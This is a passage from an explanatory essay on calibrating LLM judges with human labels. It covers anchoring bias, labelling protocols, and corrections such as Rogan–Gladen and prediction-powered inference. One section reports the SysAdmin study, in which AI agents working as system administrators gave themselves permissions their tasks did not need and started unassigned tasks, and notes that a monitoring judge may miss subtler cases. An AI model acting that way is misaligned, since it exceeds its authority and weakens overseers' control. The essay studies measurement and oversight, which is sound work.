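The suggestions did not save time, but workers who saw them also had to rate how helpful they were, which may explain the extra seconds. The suggestions did make workers more confident in their answers, and workers still adopted them when told they came from AI. Workers failed about as many attention checks with suggestions as without, so they weren't simply clicking through.

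The new labels may not all be worse, since a suggestion could remind someone of a theme they had overlooked among the 20. But the suggestions changed what the data appeared to show. The majority applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes without suggestions and to 19 with them.

### Why these labels can't measure the same judge

GPT-4's F1 score rose by 0.32 although its labels had not changed. The same thing would happen to the shop's judge. In the first calibration table, it missed 80 violations and wrongly failed 40 satisfied criteria. Suppose the reviewers see its verdicts first and go along with half of those mistakes:

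| | Independent labels | Labels given after seeing the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | 88% | 94% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Specificity | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Kappa | 0.59 | 0.79 |

The judge still passes the same 80 bad replies, but reviewers now label 40 of them good. Adding reviewers won't fix this if they all see the same verdict, because it biases them all in the same direction. They will also agree more, which will make the labels look more reliable.

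Taking the suggestions from a different model than the one being evaluated may still bias the results. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, Llama's labels had an F1 score of 0.62 against GPT-4's but only 0.44 against those of people working alone. Human labels influenced by GPT-4 would therefore probably inflate Llama's score too.

### CriticGPT and the case for help

People miss errors by themselves, which is the argument for showing them a model's opinion. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write critiques of code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested it by paying contractors to hide bugs in code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example.

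It also raised more false alarms. Its critiques contained many more invented bugs and trivial complaints than people's did. Contractors who started from its critique and edited it found about as many problems as the model alone, with fewer false alarms than the model but more than unassisted people. They often deleted its comments, so they weren't accepting everything. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a second person preferred the assisted critiques to unassisted ones more than 60% of the time, but trainers sometimes mislabelled answers after reading about invented problems. (The paper also reports that people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors. OpenAI's post gives the same 63% for a comparison with ChatGPT's critiques.)

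The result closest to the shop's problem concerns ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that one person had rated "flawless". Reviewers who read a CriticGPT critique claiming a problem lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when a second person reread "flawless" answers without a critique. This suggests that critiques reveal errors people overlook, but the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse to begin with. Some reviewers may also have believed a false critique. The other 76% of critiques didn't change the rating substantially, so most of the problems CriticGPT claimed to find were false or minor.

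### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Later studies examined the parts of a model's help separately. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), crowd workers checked the facts in sentences written by Gemini. The study compared nine forms of AI help with none. The results below are for 280 sentences on which the AI checker had low confidence and was right 60.5% of the time.

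| What people saw | Their accuracy when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

The evidence helped people when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but misled people when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Showing two opposing arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", made no detectable difference in either case.

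In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers to hard questions, with an explanation for each. On questions where the model had low confidence, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance. The improvement therefore came mostly from people accepting the model's correct answers rather than catching its mistakes.

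The best results come from a task with a lot to read. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for checking uncontested debt cases in Los Angeles. Each case has about 55 pages of documents and several legal requirements. The assistant gives a recommendation for each requirement and highlights the supporting passages. In a controlled study of 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it. On requirements that needed a long search, errors fell by up to 62%. Three people had independently annotated each case to produce the reference labels, so the assistant's advice could not inflate the measured gain.

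### When help outweighs anchoring

Let p be the share of cases in which the judge is right, g the reviewer's gain in accuracy from seeing a correct verdict, and h the loss from seeing a wrong one. Showing the verdict raises overall accuracy if:

p × g > (1 − p) × h

Higher overall accuracy isn't enough when the reviewer's job is to find violations the judge missed. In the first calibration table, the judge passed 840 criteria, 760 correctly and 80 wrongly. Suppose seeing the judge's "satisfied" verdict raises a reviewer's accuracy from 92% to 98% on the 760 correct passes but lowers it from 80% to 40% on the 80 wrong ones. The reviewer makes about 46 more correct decisions on the first group and 32 fewer on the second. Overall accuracy rises by 1.6 points, but the reviewer finds only 32 of the 80 missed violations instead of 64.

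A judge's help is most useful when it points to something the reviewer can check but would struggle to find. For the shop, that might be the line in the order record that shows the refund deadline. Help with tone is less useful, because Ana can read a 120-word reply in under a minute. Even a quotation can influence her, since highlighting "sorry again" suggests that something is wrong with it.

### Crowd workers, experts and customers

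Schroeder and colleagues' experiment used only crowd workers, and experts might resist suggestions better. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, found that experts extracting information from text adopted the model's suggestions 60% of the time and took 25% less time. That suggests experts can benefit from a model's help even though the crowd workers didn't, but the tasks were too different to compare the two adoption rates.

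Practice also changes how AI help affects reviewers. In Jain and colleagues' study, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later one, after the pool of workers had gained experience. By then, seeing the evidence no longer helped workers on the low-confidence sentences, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were without help. The shop should therefore be especially wary of showing verdicts to experienced staff.

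Expertise in one subject also doesn't qualify someone to judge every criterion. Writing in the Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam gives the example of a chatbot that explains government schemes, where an official knows whether it has quoted a rule correctly but a citizen knows whether people can follow its instructions. Similarly, the clinicians in the Rwandan study could judge medical accuracy, but patients may be better judges of empathy.

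The shop needs different reviewers for different criteria:

| Question | Reviewer |
| --- | --- |
| Is the refund procedure correct? | Someone who handles refunds |
| Does mentioning the full range count as inviting her to spend money? | The owner |
| Does the reply sound sorry? | Customers whose own orders have gone wrong |
| Does the reply blame the customer? | Crowd workers, after a test on clear examples |

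If recruiting customers is too expensive for routine review, the shop could ask a few of them to label a small set of apologies, then choose as reviewers the staff or crowd workers whose labels best match the customers' labels.

### Settling disagreements

Suppose Ana marks the draft violated and Ben marks it satisfied. A third vote would produce a label without explaining the disagreement. Tallam argues for diagnosing the cause first, because different causes need different remedies. Applied to this reply:

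| Cause | Example | What to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A reviewer's slip | Ben overlooked the last sentence | Ben's label |
| A gap in the rubric | The criterion doesn't say whether mentioning the range counts | The criterion, and any earlier labels it affects |
| Missing context | Ben didn't see an earlier email in which the customer asked for alternatives | The material that people and the judge receive |
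| A policy choice | Ana and Ben disagree about whether the shop should ever suggest alternatives | The policy, which the owner decides |

A majority vote can correct a careless mistake, but it shouldn't be used to set the shop's policy. Averaging is worse for a yes/no criterion, because a result of half a violation doesn't help anyone decide whether to send the reply.

Published research often leaves out how people reached their labels. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 computational linguistics conference papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate long-form generated text. Only 46% reported how much the reviewers agreed, rising to 51% among papers that reported having more than one reviewer. About 30% explained how they resolved disagreements, most often by majority vote (38%), averaging (24%) or reaching a consensus (17%).

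Half of the papers reported no more than 7 of the 20 details that Mei and colleagues looked for, even though any mention of a detail counted. Only about half described the guidelines that reviewers followed. Papers that used people to check model judges were not noticeably better documented. An earlier survey, *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* (2023), found that 58 of 173 papers (34%) reported agreement. The two surveys chose papers differently, so the higher figure in Mei and colleagues' survey may not mean that reporting has improved.

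A paper can reasonably omit an agreement figure when, for example, its reviewers settle every label by discussion. But readers who don't know how the labels were made can't tell whether a judge that matches 80% of them is doing well. Agreement is also hard to report carefully. Mei and colleagues, for example, give their own agreement on yes/no questions as 81% in one part of the paper and 73% in another.

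### A protocol for the complaint reply

The shop can get independent labels and still use the judge's reasons if it controls the order in which people see them. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people decide before they saw AI advice reduced over-reliance, although they did not test this themselves. For the shop, the procedure could be:

1. Ana and Ben separately receive the customer's message, the draft, the criterion and any relevant records. They don't see the judge's verdict or learn why the reply was chosen, since "low-confidence pass" would give the verdict away. The batch mixes passes and failures for the same reason.
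2. Each marks the criterion satisfied, violated or "could go either way", and copies out the words that decided it. The software saves these answers permanently.
3. The software then shows the judge's verdict and reason. Ana and Ben can record a second decision, but they have to say what they had missed.
4. If their first decisions differ, or either of them changes their mind, the owner reviews the case. She sees their first notes and makes her own decision before reading the judge's reason.
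5. She identifies the cause of the disagreement and corrects the label, the rubric, the material or the policy.

The shop uses the final decision to choose whether to send the reply, but it measures the judge against the first decisions. When those differ, the owner's first decision counts. If people reconsidered only the labels that disagreed with the judge, and the shop measured the judge against the revised labels, agreement could rise but not fall.

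The saved answers also show whether the judge's reasons help. Suppose reviewers change 30 decisions after reading the reasons. If the owner's independent decisions match 24 of the changed ones, the reasons are probably worth showing. If they match only 10, the reasons are misleading people, and the shop should stop showing them or show only the relevant records.

For the draft about the broken present, Ana first chooses "violated" and copies out "our full range is online". Ben chooses "satisfied" because the reply names no product or price. After reading the judge's reason, neither changes their mind. The owner decides that an upset customer shouldn't be sent back to the shop's catalogue, so she labels the reply "violated" and adds "or to look at other products" to the criterion. The judge's original verdict shouldn't count as an error, because the old wording allowed it. The shop has the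 judge grade the draft again under the new wording and rechecks any earlier replies that mention the range.

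## Correcting a pass rate with human labels

The shop can use the first decisions saved by Ana, Ben and the owner to measure the judge's errors and correct its pass rate. The corrected rate is a better estimate of the share of criteria that a drafting model satisfies, which is enough to compare models or follow quality from month to month. It doesn't show which replies the judge got wrong.

### Why 80% looks like 84%

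The criteria that a judge passes include satisfied ones it grades correctly and violated ones it misses, so:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

In the first calibration table, sensitivity is 0.95, specificity is 0.60 and people passed 80% of the criteria. The judge therefore passes 84% of them (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.84).

Missed violations raise the observed pass rate, and wrong rejections lower it. For this judge, the two errors cancel out when the true pass rate is about 89%. The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below that point and too low when it is above.

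| True rate | Observed rate | Error in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 67.5% | +17.5 |
| 80% | 84.0% | +4.0 |
| 90% | 89.5% | −0.5 |
| 98% | 93.9% | −4.1 |

In the middle rows, a true gap of 10 points appears as 5.5, and this shrinkage matters when choosing a judge. Statisticians call the multiplier, here 0.55, Youden's J.

Solving the equation for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

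For the shop, the corrected pass rate is (0.84 + 0.60 − 1)/0.55 = 0.44/0.55 = 0.80. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026).

Recovering 80% here does not test the formula, because the error rates came from the same table. The formula is useful for new verdicts that nobody has labelled. It can also produce impossible rates. If the judge passed 97% of a new batch, the corrected rate would be 104%, which would mean that the batch was unusual or that the judge's error rates had changed.

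### The margin of error after correction

Suppose the shop has 1,000 new verdicts without labels and a separate random sample of 200 verdicts that people have labelled, 160 satisfied and 40 violated. It doesn't know the judge's error rates exactly, so the interval around the corrected rate has to allow for errors in three estimates. With θ for the true rate and p for the observed rate, the variance is approximately:

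[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of unlabelled verdicts, m₀ is the number of labelled violations and m₁ is the number of labelled satisfied criteria. The shop's numbers give (0.000134 + 0.000240 + 0.000190)/0.3025 = 0.00187. Its square root is the standard error, 4.3 points.

That is worse than ignoring the judge and using only the 200 labels, which gives a standard error of √(0.16/200), or 2.8 points. Dividing by J undoes the shrinkage but also enlarges every sampling error.

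Lee and colleagues worked out when the formula gives a better estimate than the labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 85%, even with unlimited judge verdicts. When both are 90%, the formula is better only if the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. They estimated the error rates of seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving an old model, Alpaca-13B. None was accurate enough for the formula to help, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

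They also suggest dividing the labels unevenly between satisfied and violated criteria, depending on the judge's two error rates. For the shop, that would mean labelling about 70 violated and 130 satisfied criteria, which lowers the standard error only from 4.3 points to 4.1. This split is also hard to arrange, because nobody knows which criteria are violated until someone has labelled them.

### Prediction-powered inference

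Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, subtracts the judge's average error without estimating sensitivity or specificity:

corrected rate = judge's pass rate on unlabelled verdicts − (judge's pass rate − people's pass rate on labelled verdicts)

In the labelled sample, the judge passes 168 of 200 criteria (84%) and people pass 160 (80%), so the judge's pass rate is 4 percentage points too high. If the judge also passes 84% of the 1,000 unlabelled criteria, subtracting those 4 points gives a corrected rate of 80%.

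Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance, which for yes/no verdicts is:

p(1 − p)/n + [e − (p − θ)²]/m

The share of wrong verdicts is e, and m is the number of labels. The judge is wrong on 12% of criteria, so:

1. The first term is 0.84 × 0.16/1,000 = 0.000134.
2. The second is (0.12 − 0.04²)/200 = 0.1184/200 = 0.000592.
3. The sum is 0.000726, and the standard error is 2.7 points.

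Human labels alone would need a sample of about 220 (0.16/0.000726) to be as precise. So 1,000 verdicts from this judge improve precision about as much as 20 more human labels. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.90 would help far more. It would reduce the standard error to 2.0 points, the same as about 420 human labels alone.

The method also has a tuned version, known as PPI++:

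corrected rate = people's pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled verdicts − judge's pass rate on labelled verdicts)

Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary version, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how informative the judge is. It is about 0.55 for the shop's judge and 0.71 for the better one. The table compares the methods by giving each one's precision as the number of human labels that would be equally precise without a judge.

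| Method | Shop's judge: standard error | Worth in labels | Better judge: standard error | Worth in labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 labels alone | 2.8 points | 200 | 2.8 points | 200 |
| Rogan–Gladen formula | 4.3 points | 90 | 2.2 points | 330 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.7 points | 220 | 2.0 points | 420 |
| Tuned version | 2.4 points | 290 | 1.7 points | 530 |

With the tuned version, the shop would report 80% with a 95% interval of roughly 75% to 85%. If it treated the judge's verdicts as correct, it would report 84% with an interval of 82% to 86%, which is narrower but does not contain the true rate.

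### Simulations and a test on real votes

Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, the table's order holds for any imperfect judge that is better than guessing. The Rogan–Gladen formula is the least precise, ordinary prediction-powered inference is more precise, and the tuned version is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions.

An intuitive method reaches the same precision. People pass 90.5% of the criteria that the shop's judge passes and 25% of those it fails, so the shop can count each pass as 0.905 and each failure as 0.25, then take the average. The method also works for grades from 1 to 5, with a separate value for each grade. In a simulation where those values didn't rise in a straight line with the grade, this method was more precise than tuning a single λ.

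Their main simulations used 2,000 items, of which people had labelled 20, 100 or 200, and judges with error rates of 20% to 40%. They ran each simulation 1,000 times. The uncorrected intervals often missed the true rate, whereas all the corrected ones contained it about as often as they should. But when the judge's sensitivity and specificity were only 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of the tuned version.

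The researchers then used real votes from Chatbot Arena on three pairs of models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They kept a tenth of the votes as labels, 41 to 49 per pair, and tried 1,000 random splits. In three of the six combinations of judge and pair, the uncorrected 90% interval never contained the true win rate. The corrected intervals averaged 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 for ordinary prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 for the tuned version. But by the usual formula, the 41 to 49 votes alone would give intervals of roughly 24 to 26 points. These judges had a J of only 0.14 to 0.46, and the correction seems mainly to have prevented their errors from distorting the estimates.

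Lee and colleagues also report good coverage in a simulation of a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, using 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels. Across 21 true pass rates, the Rogan–Gladen interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time. The uncorrected interval almost never did, except near the rate at which false positives and false negatives cancel.

### How many labels a judge can save

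More verdicts from the same judge soon stop helping. With unlimited verdicts, the tuned version multiplies the worth of the labels by:

1/(1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. For yes/no verdicts, r² equals J times the difference between the share of the judge's passes that people also pass and the share of its failures that people pass. For the shop, r² is 0.55 × (0.905 − 0.25) = 0.36, so the multiplier is 1.56. This means 200 human labels can be worth at most about 313, however many verdicts the judge gives.

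To estimate the pass rate to within 3 points, the shop would need about 680 human labels without a judge, 440 with its present judge and 175 with the better one. The last two figures assume unlimited judge verdicts.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) shows that the gain from adding more model verdicts levels off quickly. The paper estimates how many of the top four results in a product search were relevant. With 30 human-labelled queries, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50 and cost $946. Labelling 18 more queries by hand would have achieved about the same reduction, so the verdicts cost over $50 for each query that people didn't have to label. However, verdicts on 3,000 queries gave almost the same result as verdicts on 60,000, so most of the spending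 was unnecessary.

In that study, people label each search result, but the score is for the whole query. The shop has the same mismatch if it labels individual criteria and reports the share of replies that satisfy all of them. The formulas above also assume independent verdicts, and verdicts on eight criteria for one bad reply are unlikely to be independent. A safer method is to sample whole replies, score each one from the labels and again from the verdicts, and apply the correction to those scores.

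### The limit when the judge is no better than the model

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can improve the estimate more than doubling the number of human labels would. With 200 human labels, the corrected pass rate could be at most as precise as one estimated from 400 human labels alone.

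A short argument shows where the two comes from, if "no more accurate" means that the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's responses are:

1. A judge that passes everything is right exactly as often as the model is.
2. Compared with that judge, a real one gains a correct verdict each time it fails a violated criterion, and loses one each time it fails a satisfied criterion.
3. If the real judge is right no more often than the model, it has lost at least as many as it has gained. At least half of its failures are therefore false alarms.
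4. So people pass at least 50% of what it fails, and at most 100% of what it passes. The difference between those shares is at most 0.5.
5. J is at most 1, so r² is at most 0.5 and the multiplier 1/(1 − r²) is at most 2.

The shop's judge is right on 88% of criteria and the drafting model satisfies 80%, so the limit doesn't apply yet, although the multiplier is below 2 anyway. The limit would apply once the drafting model satisfied more than about 92%. At 95%, out of every 1,000 criteria, the judge would fail 30 of the 50 violated ones and about 48 of the 950 satisfied ones. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, 200 human labels would then be only as precise as 250 human labels alone. The limit probably affects many judges. In MCJudgeBench, eight of the eleven set-ups were right less often than a judge that marked everything satisfied, although the benchmark's third label makes the comparison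 inexact.

The proof assumes that the human labels are correct and come from a random sample of the responses the judge grades. It also assumes that both labels and verdicts are yes or no, although a slightly weaker limit holds when the judge gives a continuous score. The judge has to be better than guessing, because reversing the verdicts of a judge that was always wrong would give the correct labels. The method must also be unbiased whatever the judge's error rates are, so the limit doesn't apply to a team that already knows those rates from other data.

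Dorner and colleagues tested how many human labels a judge model can save, using MT-Bench and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. Adding the judge rarely helped more than doubling the number of human labels would have, and did so only when leading models judged much weaker ones. A company that uses last year's model to grade this year's has a weaker model judging a stronger one.

Without the correction, a judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose its own answers to yes/no questions serve as the answer key, and every model it grades is right wherever the judge is. Any other question a model gets right is then marked wrong, so the ranking is exactly reversed. Even a judge that agrees with people 88% of the time could overstate one model's score by 12 points and understate another's by 12. Without further information, only a measured gap of more than 24 points would show which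 model is better.

### Labels from an earlier drafting model

Suppose the shop switches to a drafting model that satisfies 90% of criteria, but all its labels come from the old one, which satisfied 80%. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it passes 89.5% of the new criteria. The methods give these estimates:

| Method, using the old labels | Estimate for the new model |
| --- | --- |
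| Old labels alone | 80.0% |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 83.0% |
| Ordinary prediction-powered inference | 85.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen formula | 90.0% |

Lee and colleagues' main argument for the older formula is that the judge's average error depends on how many violations there are, so it changes with the drafting model even when the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In their simulation of this situation, only the Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased.

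The correction works only if the judge makes the same errors on both models' replies. Suppose the old model satisfies 80% of criteria and the new one satisfies 77%, but the new model's violations are subtler, so the judge catches 40% of them instead of 60%. The judge passes the new model on 87% of criteria, and the formula, still using the old specificity of 60%, corrects this to 85%. The new model then appears 5 points better than the old one when it is 3 points worse.

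*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a larger reversal in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and judges read the models' reasoning without the final answer. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Method | Math | Biology |
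| --- | --- | --- |
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, with Qwen's error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, with separate error rates and twice the labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, with labels for both | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

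In biology, the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Correcting both models' pass rates with Qwen's error rates gave a much worse result than leaving them uncorrected, and the interval did not reflect the error.

In math, the values of J were 0.52 and 0.40, and the interval for the difference included zero. Sharing the error rates still produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model. Fiedler therefore treats a detectable difference in J as a reason not to share labels, but doesn't assume that sharing is safe when no difference is detected.

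Tuned prediction-powered inference did best overall, using the same total number of labels as the shared version. When the judge is poor, it gives the judge's grades little weight and relies mainly on the human labels. But it overstated Gemma's lead in biology, and its interval excluded the true difference. The method is unbiased over repeated samples, so the cause may be the single random split into labelled and unlabelled questions.

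Prediction-powered inference with old labels has the same problem. Fiedler shows that it is unbiased only when λ is 1/J, which reduces it to the Rogan–Gladen formula. In simulations where the true gap was 5 points and the first model's J was 0.3, the shared formula became less accurate than the raw verdicts once the second model's J was 0.3 higher.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method between these two that builds the judge's rates of correct and false passes into the estimate. One version lets those rates differ between groups of responses.

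### SysAdmin's 51 flagged runs

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) used the Rogan–Gladen formula to measure power-seeking, such as an AI agent giving itself permissions that its task doesn't require. Seven models worked as system administrators on isolated Linux machines and completed 2,800 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the records and flagged 51 of them, or 1.8%.

Two people reviewed all 51 flagged records and rejected 11 of the flags. They also read 51 randomly chosen unflagged records, agreed that all were harmless, and then read more with the same result. The researchers concluded that all 2,749 unflagged records were harmless. That gave the judge a perfect rate for catching power-seeking, and a rate of 2,749/2,760, or 0.996, for recognising harmless records. (They count power-seeking as the positive result, so they call the first rate sensitivity and the second specificity.)

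Under that assumption, the correction removes the 11 false alarms, so the overall rate falls from 51/2,800 to 40/2,800, or 1.4%. The formula gives the same answer.

The unflagged records are the weak point. Azarm and colleagues found no power-seeking in 51 of them, but at 95% confidence the rate among unflagged records could still be as high as 5.7%. At that rate, the judge would have missed about 157 cases and caught only a fifth of the power-seeking, and the true overall rate would be 7%. The extra reading lowers this bound, but they don't say how many more records they read. They would need about 200 unflagged records without power-seeking to rule out 40 missed cases, enough to double the reported rate. They acknowledge that they extended the result from a sample to every unflagged record.

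In a separate check, the judge flagged all 40 runs in which a model had instructions to seek power. That shows it can detect blatant cases, but any it misses in ordinary work are likely to be subtler.

Choosing records by the judge's verdict also distorts the error rates. Of the 102 records in the initial sample, 62 were harmless, and the judge had cleared only 51 of those (82%). With that figure, the formula would give a power-seeking rate of −19%. The researchers avoided this by counting all the unflagged records. A simpler method is to multiply each group's share of all records by the power-seeking rate that human reviewers found in it, then add the results: 1.8% × 40/51 for flagged records, plus 98.2% × 0 for the others.

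The researchers used the same pair of error rates to correct the scores of all seven models, the practice that failed in Fiedler's biology test. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest corrected rate, 5.6%, but the researchers say some of its flagged behaviour was hallucination, such as starting on tasks nobody had assigned. If its records had a higher false-alarm rate than the other models' records, the correction subtracted too little from its score and too much from the others'. The formula gives −0.4% for Grok 4 Fast, which had no flags, and the researchers report this as zero.

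### When error rates drift

A judge's error rates can also change while the drafting model stays the same, for example if customers start complaining about something new or the supplier updates the judge. Prediction-powered inference handles this if every batch has its own random sample of labels. Divekar warns that the correction can fail when the labelled queries are older than the ones it is applied to.

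Fresh labels for every batch are expensive. With 50 labels and 1,000 verdicts a month, the tuned version gives the shop a standard error of about 4.6 points, so it could easily miss a 5-point fall. Pooling four months of labels would halve the standard error of the labels alone, but it would average away any change during those months.

A monthly sample of 50 labels also can't reliably show whether the judge has changed, because it contains only about ten violations. A judge that still catches 60% of violations will catch four or fewer out of ten about one time in six, so one bad month is weak evidence that the judge has changed. The shop could label a larger sample when it expects a change, and use the small monthly samples to look for changes it didn't expect.

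A new judge can grade replies that people have already labelled, so measuring its error rates requires no new human work. But if the drafting model changes, people have to label a fresh random sample of the new model's replies.
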